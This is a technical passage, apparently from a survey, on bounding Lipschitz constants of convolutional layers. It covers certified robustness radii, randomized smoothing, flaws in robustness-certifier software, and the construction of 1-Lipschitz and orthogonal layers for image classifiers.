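The lower limit holds because some input confined to a single patch is stretched by at least ‖T‖₂. For the kernel [1, −1], the upper limit is √2 · √2 = 2, which is the exact constant. A 3 × 3 layer normalized by ‖T‖₂ can have any constant from 1 to 3. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the true norm depends on stride and padding, but say that it differs from ‖T‖₂ only by a factor of "some predefined K". K is at most √(hw), but its actual value depends on the weights.

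In Singla and Feizi's figures for ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, the true norm is between 1.65 and 2.72 times ‖T‖₂ in the 3 × 3 layers and 3.9 times in the 7 × 7 first layer. Singla and Feizi proved the upper limit for T and for three other ways of arranging the coefficients in a matrix, and their bound is the smallest of the four results. It exceeds the true norm by 2% to 55% in the 3 × 3 layers and by 81% in the first layer.

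### Zero padding and stride

Most networks surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping it. The edges then cut off the waves, so they are no longer exact singular vectors. For [1, −1] on n pixels, the norm with zero padding is 2cos(π/(2n + 1)), which is 1.998 for n = 32. For n = 3 it is 1.80, which is larger than the circular norm of √3 ≈ 1.73, so the circular norm is not always an upper bound for a zero-padded layer. The zero-padded norm can also be larger in trained networks. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) lists a ResNet-18 layer with norm 4.39 under circular padding and 4.41 under zero padding.

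The exact algorithm for circular convolution can also give an upper bound on the norm of a zero-padded layer. For a k × k filter, we place the n × n image in a square of side n + k − 1, fill the rest with zeros and let the square wrap around. When the filter crosses the edge of the original image, it covers only zeros beyond that edge, so the outputs at the image's positions are the same as with zero padding. Discarding the other outputs cannot increase the length of the result, so the norm of the zero-padded layer is at most the circular norm at size n + k − 1.

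A layer with stride s computes only every s-th output in each direction, so the norm at stride 1 is still an upper bound, though it can be too large. With stride 2, the kernel [1, −1] computes x_1 − x_2, x_3 − x_4 and so on. These patches don't overlap, so the norm is exactly √2, which is the norm of the reshaped kernel.

Computing the norm exactly requires combining frequencies, because s² different waves coincide at the positions that a stride of s keeps. Szegedy and colleagues' formula places the s² response matrices side by side, but then multiplies by 1/s² instead of the correct 1/s. For example, a 1 × 1 filter with weight 1 and stride 2 keeps a quarter of the pixels unchanged, so its norm is 1, but the printed formula gives ½. AlexNet's first layer has stride 4. If Szegedy and colleagues used the printed formula to obtain its norm of 2.75, the correct value is 11, and AlexNet's product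 of layer norms is four times the value calculated from their figures.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

Power iteration is the standard way to estimate the spectral norm of a matrix M without computing every singular value. It starts with a random vector v, replaces it with MᵀMv, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. Multiplying by MᵀM scales the part of v along the i-th singular direction by σ_i², so v gradually aligns with the direction that has the largest singular value. In AutoLip, Scaman and Virmaux use this iteration and obtain MᵀMv as the gradient of ½‖f(v) − f(0)‖², where f is the layer.

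The estimate ‖Mv‖ is how much the layer stretches one unit vector, so it approaches the norm from below and cannot guarantee an upper bound. It also converges slowly if the two largest singular values are close. On random 2,000 × 1,000 matrices, Delattre and colleagues found that the estimate was on average 3.3% too low after 10 steps and 0.14% after 100.

Their alternative, Gram iteration, changes the matrix instead of a vector. It replaces G with G*G, where G* is the conjugate transpose, and repeats. Each step squares all the singular values. The square root of the sum of their squares, known as the Frobenius norm, is easy to compute from the matrix entries and is never less than the largest singular value. After t − 1 steps, taking the 2^(t−1)-th root of the Frobenius norm gives

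(σ_1^(2^t) + σ_2^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t) ≥ σ_1.

If the singular values are 1 and 0.9, the successive bounds are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. Each is a valid upper bound, so one can stop after any step. On the random matrices, 10 steps took 1.8 milliseconds and gave a bound less than 0.001% too high. Power iteration took 1,000 steps and 104 milliseconds to reach similar accuracy, approaching the true value from below. For a convolution, Gram iteration runs on the small matrices of all n² frequencies in parallel, and the largest result bounds the circular norm.

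*Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends the method to zero padding. One version slides the filter over itself instead of multiplying matrices. For [1, −1], the first step gives (−1, 2, −1). The absolute values add up to 4, and the square root of this sum, 2, bounds the spectral norm for any image size. Another version multiplies the circular bound by (1/(1 − α))^(1/2^t), where α = 2^t⌊k/2⌋/n for a filter of width k. The inequality in the proof requires twice this α, but the difference is small for large images. With a 3 × 3 filter, n = 224 and t = 5, doubling α raises the factor from 1.005 to 1.011.

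### The Toeplitz bound and reported accuracy

The matrix of a zero-padded convolution is built from Toeplitz matrices, whose entries are constant along each diagonal. Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021), in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*, used this structure to derive a bound that does not depend on the size of the image:

norm ≤ √( Σ_i max over θ of Σ_j |K̂_ij(θ)|² ),

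where i runs over output channels, j over input channels and θ over all pairs of real frequencies. With a single output channel, this is the peak of the frequency response. With many, it can be far too large, because it adds up the worst cases of the separate channels. A layer that copies 512 channels unchanged has norm 1, but its bound is √512 ≈ 22.6.

Araujo and colleagues search for each peak on a grid of 10 × 10 frequencies. A grid can miss the peak, so for 3 × 3 filters the result must be multiplied by 1/(1 − 2/10) = 1.25 to guarantee an upper bound. They report results that average 0.992 of the true norm with one input channel and 0.984 with 32, and that take about half a millisecond to compute. An upper bound cannot be less than the true norm, so these figures apparently omit the factor of 1.25.

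In their comparison, the method of Sedghi and colleagues gives only 0.43 of the true norm for single-channel kernels. The difference in padding cannot explain this, because by the same grid inequality, the circular norm of a 3 × 3 kernel is at least 1 − 2/n times the zero-padded norm, or 94% for n = 32. In ResNet-18, Delattre and colleagues found that the two norms were within 1% of each other in every layer. The table gives their results, with 100 steps of power iteration under zero padding.

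| Method | First layer | Last 3 × 3 layer | Time, whole network | Network bound relative to power iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 15.91 | 7.43 | 0.71 s | 1 |
| Sedghi and colleagues | 15.91 | 7.48 | 185 s | 1.47 |
| Gram iteration | 15.91 | 7.48 | 0.039 s | 1.47 |
| Singla and Feizi | 28.89 | 7.60 | 0.50 s | 88 |
| Toeplitz bound | 22.25 | 57.33 | 0.039 s | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

The last column varies so much because the errors of single layers multiply. The differences between circular and zero padding in each layer would account for only a few per cent of the 47% excess, and the rest is unexplained. Singla and Feizi's bound is also no longer guaranteed to hold if the four norms are computed by power iteration. In one layer, the bound computed this way was 2.03, below the reference value of 2.05.

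On this evidence, Gram iteration is the best choice for a certified bound, as long as the bound accounts for zero padding. Power iteration is useful for a quick estimate, or when the small matrices would take too much memory.

### Convolutions that preserve distances

Dividing the kernel [1, −1] by 2 gives a layer with Lipschitz constant 1, but that layer shrinks almost every input and maps constant images to zero. To avoid shrinking any input, a layer with constant 1 must preserve all distances. With one input and one output channel, this requires |K̂(θ)| = 1 at every frequency θ. Equivalently, the squared kernel coefficients must sum to 1, and the kernel must be orthogonal to every shifted copy of itself.

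Suppose such a kernel has two or more nonzero coefficients, the first a and the last b. If we shift a copy until its a lies on the original's b, no other nonzero coefficients overlap, so the inner product is ab, which is not zero. The kernel can therefore have only one nonzero coefficient, equal to 1 or −1, and the layer can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. The same argument works for a two-dimensional kernel if we read its coefficients row by row.

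Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, state this result for circular padding and kernels of any size. The result needs the image side to be large enough, for which 2k − 1 is sufficient, because on a smaller image the shifted kernel can wrap around and overlap the original at the other end. For example, on a circle of 3 pixels, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) preserves all distances although it is not a shift. In their proof, they correctly derive that the coefficients add up to ±1 and their squares to 1, but then wrongly assume that all nonzero coefficients are equal, which is false for this kernel.

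When filters are much smaller than the image, a layer that filters each channel separately still cannot preserve distances unless it only shifts each channel. Several channels together can preserve distances with other filters. For example, the filters [½, ½] and [½, −½], applied to the same input, produce two outputs that jointly preserve distances, since |1 + e^{iθ}|²/4 + |1 − e^{iθ}|²/4 = 1 at every frequency. Orthogonal convolutions likewise combine channels to preserve distances.

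LipNeXt shifts some channels by one pixel in each of four directions and separately mixes the channels at each pixel with orthogonal matrices. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Hu and colleagues obtained 85.0% accuracy when they shifted a quarter of the channels. Accuracy fell to 79.0% when they shifted every channel, and to 62.2% when they shifted none, because no information could then pass between pixels before the final pooling. Zero padding pushes some pixels off the edge, so it doesn't preserve distances as circular padding does, but using it lowered accuracy only to 84.6%.

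## From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed radius

Whether a bound on the Lipschitz constant rules out a change of answer depends on the margin, the top score minus the runner-up's. Suppose the scores have Lipschitz constant L in Euclidean distance and the margin at an input x is m > 0. Then the classifier gives the same answer at every point whose distance from x is less than

m / (√2 · L).

A distance with this property is a certified radius. The theorem appears in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018).

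To prove it, move the input by δ. Let a be the change in the top class's score and b the change in the score of some rival class. The Lipschitz condition limits the length of the whole vector of changes, so a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖². The rival gains b − a on the top class, and

(b − a)² = 2(a² + b²) − (a + b)² ≤ 2L²‖δ‖².

The gain is therefore at most √2 · L‖δ‖. Every other class's score starts at least m below the predicted class's score, so the prediction cannot change while √2 · L‖δ‖ is less than m.

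The √2 comes from the worst case, b = −a, in which the top score falls by as much as the rival's rises. With L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, the radius is 0.34/1.414 = 0.24. The smallest change in the scores that closes this gap lowers one by 0.17 and raises the other by 0.17, and its length is √(0.17² + 0.17²) = 0.24. Because L = 1, the input has to move at least as far as the scores do.

As with the rescaling of AlexNet's last layer, multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't affect robustness. The margin becomes 3.4 and the Lipschitz constant becomes 10, so the radius is still 0.24.

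The factor depends on the norm. If L bounds the ratio of the largest change in any score to the largest change in any pixel, both scores can move by the full L‖δ‖ in opposite directions, so the radius is m/(2L).

Bounding the difference between two scores directly often gives a larger radius. If the top score minus the score of class j has Lipschitz constant L_j, the answer is stable up to the smallest value of (score gap to class j)/L_j over all rivals j. This radius is never smaller than the one from L, since L_j is at most √2 · L, and it can be much larger when the scores rise and fall together. For example, the scores 10x + 0.5 and 9x together have L = √181 ≈ 13.5, which gives a radius of 0.026 at x = 0. Their difference, x + 0.5, has constant 1, which gives a radius of 0.5, the exact distance to the boundary. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023) build a training method on this per-class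 bound in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain an easily computed bound on L_j by multiplying the combined Lipschitz constant of all layers before the last by ‖w_top − w_j‖₂, the distance between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix.

### Using the constant near one input

The theorem only needs the Lipschitz constant to hold between x and the points it covers. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, accordingly use a local constant. Let L_j(R) be the constant of the score difference within distance R of x. The answer is then stable up to the distance

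max over R of min{ R, min over j of (score gap to class j) / L_j(R) }.

The cap at R is necessary because L_j(R) applies only inside the ball. A larger ball raises the cap but can also raise L_j(R), so one searches for the best R.

Suppose the score gap between two classes is 1 for every input up to x = 1 and then falls with slope 100, so the decision boundary is at x = 1.01. From x = 0, the global constant of 100 certifies a radius of only 0.01, but the gap is constant within distance 1, so the local version certifies a radius of 1. Hein and Andriushchenko argue that this case is typical because an ideal robust classifier is almost constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them, and the global constant reflects only the transitions.

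The argument depends on how the scores represent the classes. A score gap of 1.01 − x produces the same answer for every input in the example, and its global constant is 1, so it certifies the full distance of 1.01 from x = 0. A global constant is therefore too coarse for networks with steep transitions, but a network trained to avoid them can make the same decisions.

Hein and Andriushchenko computed their radii for networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, because the computation their bound requires grows quickly with depth. The local radii were on average about 1.4 to 8 times as large as the global ones, depending on the data set and the training method. They computed the global radii with the product bound, so this gain reflects both the looseness of that bound and the difference between local and global constants.

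### Why an ordinary network's certificate is nearly useless

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 photograph. ResNet-56 is an ordinary residual network with 56 layers, and the other is a 1-Lipschitz network, built so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but its margin falls to zero about 0.07 away from the photograph. The 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of 0.34, which corresponds to a certified radius of about 0.24. Although its margin is 30 times smaller, its prediction provably stays the same up to more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56's prediction changes.

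ResNet-56's margin falls by 10.2 over a distance of 0.07, an average rate of about 146, so L must be at least 103. Even the exact constant could not certify a radius of more than 0.07, and the available upper bounds are far looser. With a bound as large as the 3.62 × 10⁷ that AutoLip gave for AlexNet, a margin of 10.2 would certify a radius of 2 × 10⁻⁷, whereas changing one pixel by one grey level moves the image a distance of 0.004.

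Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much of the problem comes from the bound. For an ordinary small convolutional network on 28 × 28 images, the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one grey level in nine pixels. The attack they used needed a median distance of 0.97, about 80 times as far. They split this discrepancy into three factors:

| Source of the discrepancy | Ordinary network | After margin training |
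|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on L instead of the global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Local certificate instead of the distance at which the attack succeeds | 1.82 | 1.15 |

They estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find. These estimates may be too low, which would make 39.9 too high. Still, most of the slack in this network came from the bound, and very little from using a global constant.

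Their remedy, margin training, adds √2 · cL to every wrong class's score during training, so the network must reach a certified radius of c to get a low loss. This raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02. Changing one pixel from black to white is a perturbation of length 1, so for more than half of the test images, no change to a single pixel could alter the network's answer.

The method also worked on a 16-layer wide residual network for photographs of house numbers, which Tsuzuku and colleagues believed was the largest network certified yet. The median radius was 0.029, enough to cover a change of one grey level in 54 of the input values. A variant with some layers replaced and c = 0.1 raised the median to more than 0.08, but its accuracy was 86%, compared with 98% after ordinary training. Other methods that limited the weights gave no comparable guarantee, partly because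 batch normalization, which rescales each channel, undid the limits.

### Stable, correct and not yet attacked

A certified radius guarantees that the classifier's answer is stable, but the answer may still be wrong. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" for every photograph has L = 0 and an unlimited certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the fraction of images that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a stated size.

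Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, certified a CIFAR-10 network's answers for 46.12% of test images at a radius of 0.141, but only 35.95% of test images were both certified and correctly classified. More than a fifth of the certified answers were therefore wrong, and the network provably gives the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Stability is also undesirable if the radius is so large that the ball includes images that belong to another class.

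Saying that no attack has yet succeeded is a weaker claim, because a better search may still succeed. Tsuzuku and colleagues give the example of defensive distillation, a training method that was a prominent defence until Carlini and Wagner showed how to fool the networks it produced.

Certificates give a lower bound on the share of stable answers, and attacks give an upper bound. On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, Tobler and colleagues certified 95.74% of the answers at radius 0.3, and their attacks failed to change 97.46%. For the 1.72% of answers that were neither certified nor changed, it is unknown whether a perturbation of that size could change them.

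### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing obtains a Lipschitz function from any classifier, even one whose Lipschitz constant is very large or unknown. It adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common class. Let the vote share p_c(x) be the probability that the network assigns class c to a noisy copy of x. The vote share changes gradually with x even where the network's output changes abruptly, because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs overlap almost completely.

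The vote share's Lipschitz constant is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.40/σ. Using this constant directly limits the certified radius to 1.25σ, because the gap between two shares cannot exceed 1. A share changes more slowly near 0 or 1 than near ½, so stretching the ends of the scale gives a larger radius. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t. Its inverse provides the stretching, with Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. Salman, Li and colleagues (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that the transformed share Φ⁻¹(p_c(x)) has Lipschitz constant at most 1/σ for every base classifier.

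The proof looks for the base classifier whose vote share changes fastest. Write a noisy copy as x + σZ, where Z is standard Gaussian noise, and move x in a direction u of length 1. The share of class c then changes at the rate

(1/σ) · E[Z·u, counted only where the network answers c].

For a fixed share p, this rate is largest when the network answers c on the copies with the largest values of Z·u, since replacing any of them with a copy that has a smaller value would lower the average. The share therefore changes fastest for a classifier that answers c on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to u. If x lies at a distance t inside that boundary, then p = Φ(t/σ), so Φ⁻¹(p) = t/σ, which changes by 1/σ per unit of distance. For any other classifier with the same share, Φ⁻¹(p) changes at most this fast.

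Now let A be the class with the largest share at x and B the runner-up. When x moves by δ, the transformed share of A falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ, and that of any rival rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is therefore stable within

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The denominator contains 2 instead of √2 because the bound applies to each transformed share separately, so both may change at the full rate. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, derived this radius by a different argument. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the two shares alone, because for any larger perturbation, some base classifier with the same shares at x would give a different answer.

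Nobody can compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top class and 100,000 new ones to calculate a lower confidence limit for p_A. They set p_B to 1 minus that limit, and the procedure abstains if the limit is not above ½. On one graphics card, certifying an image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. If the Lipschitz constant is already known, the deterministic certificate needs only one pass through the network, a subtraction and a division.

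Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the confidence limit for p_A is 0.99993, and the radius is about 3.8σ. With a million copies, all given the same label, the radius would rise only to about 4.3σ. More noise increases the radius but makes the images harder to recognize.

Because the noise is random, each certified radius in these experiments had up to a 0.1% chance of being too large, so one should expect up to ten such errors in 10,000 certifications. A deterministic certificate has no such error if its bound on L is valid. The smoothing guarantee applies to the ideal vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker could move an image, within its certified radius, to a place where the vote is almost even, so that a prediction based on a limited sample usually abstains. The guarantee covers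 only the smoothed classifier, and the original network is as fragile as before when used without noise.

In return, smoothing works with base networks of any size and with any type of layer, although in practice the network needs training on noisy images to recognize them. This generality made smoothing the first method to give useful certificates on ImageNet.

### Certificates that fail in software

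The margin theorem assumes exact real arithmetic and a valid upper bound on L. A program that computes the certificate can violate either assumption. Since L is in the denominator, underestimating it makes the radius too large.

Power iteration, which approaches each layer's norm from below, carries this risk whenever it stops early. Delattre and colleagues found an average error of 3.3% after 10 steps on random matrices. If power iteration underestimates the norm of each of ten layers by that much, the product is 29% too low and the radius 40% too large. In an ordinary network, the slack in the product bound may offset such an error, but a network designed to make that bound tight has little slack. Tsuzuku and colleagues propose adding an error term based on how much the estimate changed in the last step. They put the chance of still underestimating a layer's norm below 10⁻¹² with 128 random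 starting vectors.

Tobler and colleagues found three further flaws in the certifier that Leino, Wang and Fredrikson released for their 2021 globally robust networks. One was in the step of power iteration that divides a vector by its length. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added 10⁻⁹ to the length. When a layer's weights are tiny, 10⁻⁹ is larger than the length, so the vector shrinks at every step and the estimated norm is too small.

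To exploit the flaw, they trained an ordinary MNIST classifier with an accuracy of 98.45%. They then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which leaves the product of the two layers' norms unchanged. The certifier reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, almost every image that the network classified correctly. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the certifier had declared robust. (Brau and colleagues describe the share of successful attacks as greater than 98.42%, but it was 86.82%.)

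The code also mishandled ties. When searching for the strongest rival, it excluded every class whose score equalled the top score, instead of only the top class. If all scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the answer at any radius, although the margin and the correct radius were both zero. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that produces such a tie, and Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for all three data sets they tried.

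Rounding caused the remaining flaw. For a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸ and −10⁻³⁸, near the limit of what 32-bit numbers can represent, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0 and certified every answer at every radius.

Tobler and colleagues then wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language whose compiler checks proofs about the code. The certifier uses Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and computes with exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. When it shortens a fraction to 16 decimal places, it adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes square roots with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces an estimate r of √x with (r + x/r)/2. If the first estimate is above √x, later estimates never fall below it. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms.

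These precautions barely reduced the certified share. On the MNIST network, the new certifier certified 95.74% of the answers, compared with 95.76% for the unverified code. The drawback was the time needed to compute the Lipschitz bounds, which was 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10 network. Each answer then took only about 8 milliseconds to certify. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

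The Dafny proof also doesn't cover rounding error. It assumes a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every layer, so its scores can differ slightly from those in the theorem. Brau and colleagues raise a related concern about LipNeXt, which uses reduced precision while training its orthogonal matrices. If rounding left each of 100 layers with a norm of 1.001 instead of 1, the product bound would be 1.105, and a radius calculated with L = 1 would be about 10% larger than that bound justifies.

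## Layers and training methods that fix the constant in advance

A bound computed after ordinary training is usually too large to certify a useful radius. Another approach is to choose the bound first and train only networks that satisfy it. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the product bound for the whole network is also 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by √2. Choosing 1 only sets the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect predictions. Methods impose the limit through the training loss, a formula that produces the weights, or the step that updates them.

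### Penalties

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push the rows of each weight matrix towards being perpendicular and of length 1, which would make all its singular values equal to 1. Their penalty is (β/2)‖WWᵀ − I‖². Minimizing it fully after every training step would take too long, so they take a single step towards the minimum:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This replaces each singular value σ with σ + βσ(1 − σ²), so values below 1 rise and values above 1 fall. The correction is weak. With β = 0.0003, which they used for CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 falls only to 1.9982. If the classification loss raises that singular value by 0.001 per step, the two effects balance at about 1.7, and the product bound for ten such layers is about 200. The singular values in the trained networks clustered tightly around 1, but the method does not guarantee this. Multiplying the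 layer norms measured after training still gives a bound, but not one fixed in advance.

For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues apply the penalty to the reshaped kernel and divide the output by the square root of the number of filter positions, the correction factor derived earlier. They combine branches of the network with a weighted average instead of a sum, so the Lipschitz constant of the result is at most the largest among the branches. The extra step adds little computation for convolutions. For large fully connected layers, they apply it to a random 30% of the rows each time.

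On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, a one-step attack left the Parseval network with 55.4% accuracy and an ordinary network with 44.6%. But when both networks also trained on adversarial examples, the ordinary one was more accurate against the largest perturbations, with 51.8% to the Parseval network's 39.6%. A one-step attack is also a weak test. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the Parseval method because it provides no guarantee.

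*Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) adds a penalty on a computed bound, LipSDP, to the training objective. The trained network has a valid bound, but the size of that bound depends on how heavily the penalty is weighted against the prediction error. The method covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Spectral normalization

A formula W = Φ(θ) can guarantee that W has norm at most 1 for every value of the free parameters θ. Gradient descent can then change θ without restriction. Each training step has to evaluate Φ and differentiate through it, but after training one can usually compute W once and store it.

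The simplest such formula is spectral normalization, W = θ/‖θ‖₂. Power iteration computes ‖θ‖₂, and because the weights change little between training steps, each run can start from the previous run's vector. According to the technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), one iteration per training step is then enough.

Miyato and colleagues designed the method for image generation, where an approximate limit suffices. Its reshaped kernel and power iteration can each underestimate a convolution's norm, so *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) classes it as a heuristic without a guaranteed bound. Gram iteration on the full convolution would avoid both problems.

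Dividing a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm shrinks every singular value, even when the norm is exact. A layer with singular values 2 and 0.5 ends up with 1 and 0.25. If ten such layers have aligned singular vectors, together they shrink the weaker direction by a factor of about a million. The network is then 1-Lipschitz but responds to most input changes far less than the limit allows, which keeps its margins small.

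An orthogonal layer has all its singular values equal to 1, so it preserves the length of every vector. This also removes the misalignment that loosens the product bound. Only the activations can still loosen the bound, so many 1-Lipschitz networks replace the ReLU with MaxMin, which sorts the units in pairs.

### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

Björck iteration turns a matrix into a nearby orthogonal one by repeating

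A ← A(I + ½(I − AᵀA)).

This is the Parseval step with β = ½, but here it runs inside the network until the singular values are close to 1. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, 0.869, 0.975 and then 0.999. Common implementations use about 3 iterations in training and 15 at inference. Stopping early is safe, provided that no singular value is above 2 at the start. Each step replaces σ with 1.5σ − 0.5σ³, which is at most 1 because

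1 − (1.5σ − 0.5σ³) = ½(σ − 1)²(σ + 2) ≥ 0.

BCOP, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses orthogonal matrices to build orthogonal convolutions. It splits the channel space into two perpendicular parts, leaves one in place and shifts the other by one pixel. This preserves all distances, and repeating it with different splits builds a larger filter. A k × k filter requires 2k − 1 matrices. The result is an ordinary kernel, so BCOP adds no computation at inference, but it can't produce every orthogonal convolution.

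SOC, short for skew orthogonal convolution, uses the matrix exponential. A matrix A is skew-symmetric if Aᵀ = −A, and θ − θᵀ has this property for every square θ. The exponential

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. For a convolution, powers of A mean applying the same filter repeatedly. SOC uses 5 terms of the series in training and 12 at inference. If the filter's norm is at most 1, the omitted terms change the layer's norm by at most 0.01 in training and by less than 3 × 10⁻⁹ at inference. SOC is expensive at inference because it has to apply the filter again for each term. Singla and Feizi's 2022 version shortened a training epoch by more than 30% for networks with many SOC layers.

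The Cayley transform replaces the infinite series with one matrix inverse:

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, with A = θ − θᵀ.

The matrix I + A is always invertible. If (I + A)x = 0, then xᵀx + xᵀAx = 0, and xᵀAx is 0 for any skew-symmetric A, so x must be 0. Because I + A and I − A commute, multiplying Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A) by Q gives I.

Take, for example, θ with rows (5, 2) and (1.5, 7). The diagonal cancels in θ − θᵀ, which leaves A with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). Then I − A has rows (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1), and the inverse of I + A is the same matrix divided by 1.25. Multiplying them gives

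Q = (1/1.25) × [0.75, −1; 1, 0.75] = [0.6, −0.8; 0.8, 0.6],

where the semicolon separates the rows. Each row has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the rows are perpendicular. Q is a rotation by about 53°.

Putting a in place of 0.5 gives a rotation by 2 arctan a. This angle approaches 180° as a grows but never reaches it, so the formula cannot produce −I. Nor can it produce any other orthogonal matrix with −1 as an eigenvalue, including all reflections of the plane. The exponential reaches 180° but cannot produce reflections either. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, point out that multiplying Q by a fixed diagonal matrix of 1s and −1s would supply the missing matrices. But gradient descent can't search over these sign patterns, and random ones did not improve their results.

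For a convolution with circular padding, Trockman and Kolter apply the formula to the small response matrix at each frequency, which makes every singular value of the layer equal to 1. With c channels and n × n pixels, this takes on the order of n²c³ operations. The resulting filter can be as large as the image. For 3 × 3 filters on 32 × 32 images, the intermediate results take about 170 times as much memory as the filter. The method cannot handle stride directly, because a layer that discards pixels has no inverse. LOT, which also works frequency by frequency, computes θ(θᵀθ)^(−1/2) with ten steps of Newton's method.

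BRO, which Lai and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses a block reflector:

Q = I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ.

The matrix P = θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ projects onto the column space of θ, so P² = P and Q² = (I − 2P)² = I − 4P + 4P = I. Since Q is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. With the single column θ = (1, 2), the result is [0.6, −0.8; −0.8, −0.6], a reflection that the Cayley transform cannot produce. A single block reflector cannot produce the 53° rotation, but two in succession can. Brau and colleagues list the formula for a square θ, but an invertible square θ always gives Q = −I, which leaves nothing to learn. The formula is useful when θ has fewer columns than rows, and it then requires inverting only a small matrix. BRO convolutions still require Fourier transforms.

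### Rescaled and residual layers

An exactly orthogonal matrix is not necessary for a bound of 1. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, start from any matrix P and rescale its columns. Their layer, AOL, uses W = PD, where D is diagonal with entries

D_i = (Σ_j |PᵀP|_ij)^(−1/2).

To see why this works, write M = PᵀP and use ab ≤ ½(a² + b²):

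‖PDx‖² = Σ_ij M_ij D_i x_i D_j x_j ≤ Σ_i D_i² x_i² Σ_j |M_ij| = ‖x‖².

(Hu and colleagues print the formula with the exponent −1 instead of −½, which would turn the 1 × 1 matrix 0.1 into 10.)

If P has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then PᵀP has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), with sums 2 and 3. Dividing the columns of P by the square roots of these sums, √2 and √3, gives a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.41, so the bound of 1 is exact but one direction shrinks. If the columns of P are perpendicular, PᵀP is diagonal and the result is exactly orthogonal. Training tends to move P toward this case. The guarantee needs no inverse and doesn't depend on an iteration converging. For a convolution, the sums come from convolving the kernel with itself.

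CPL, the convex potential layer, comes from Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*. It is a residual layer with a built-in activation σ, such as the ReLU:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

When x changes by Δx, the activations change by SWΔx, where S is a diagonal matrix of slopes between 0 and 1. The output therefore changes by (I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖₂²)Δx. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW lie between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the eigenvalues of I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖₂² lie between −1 and 1.

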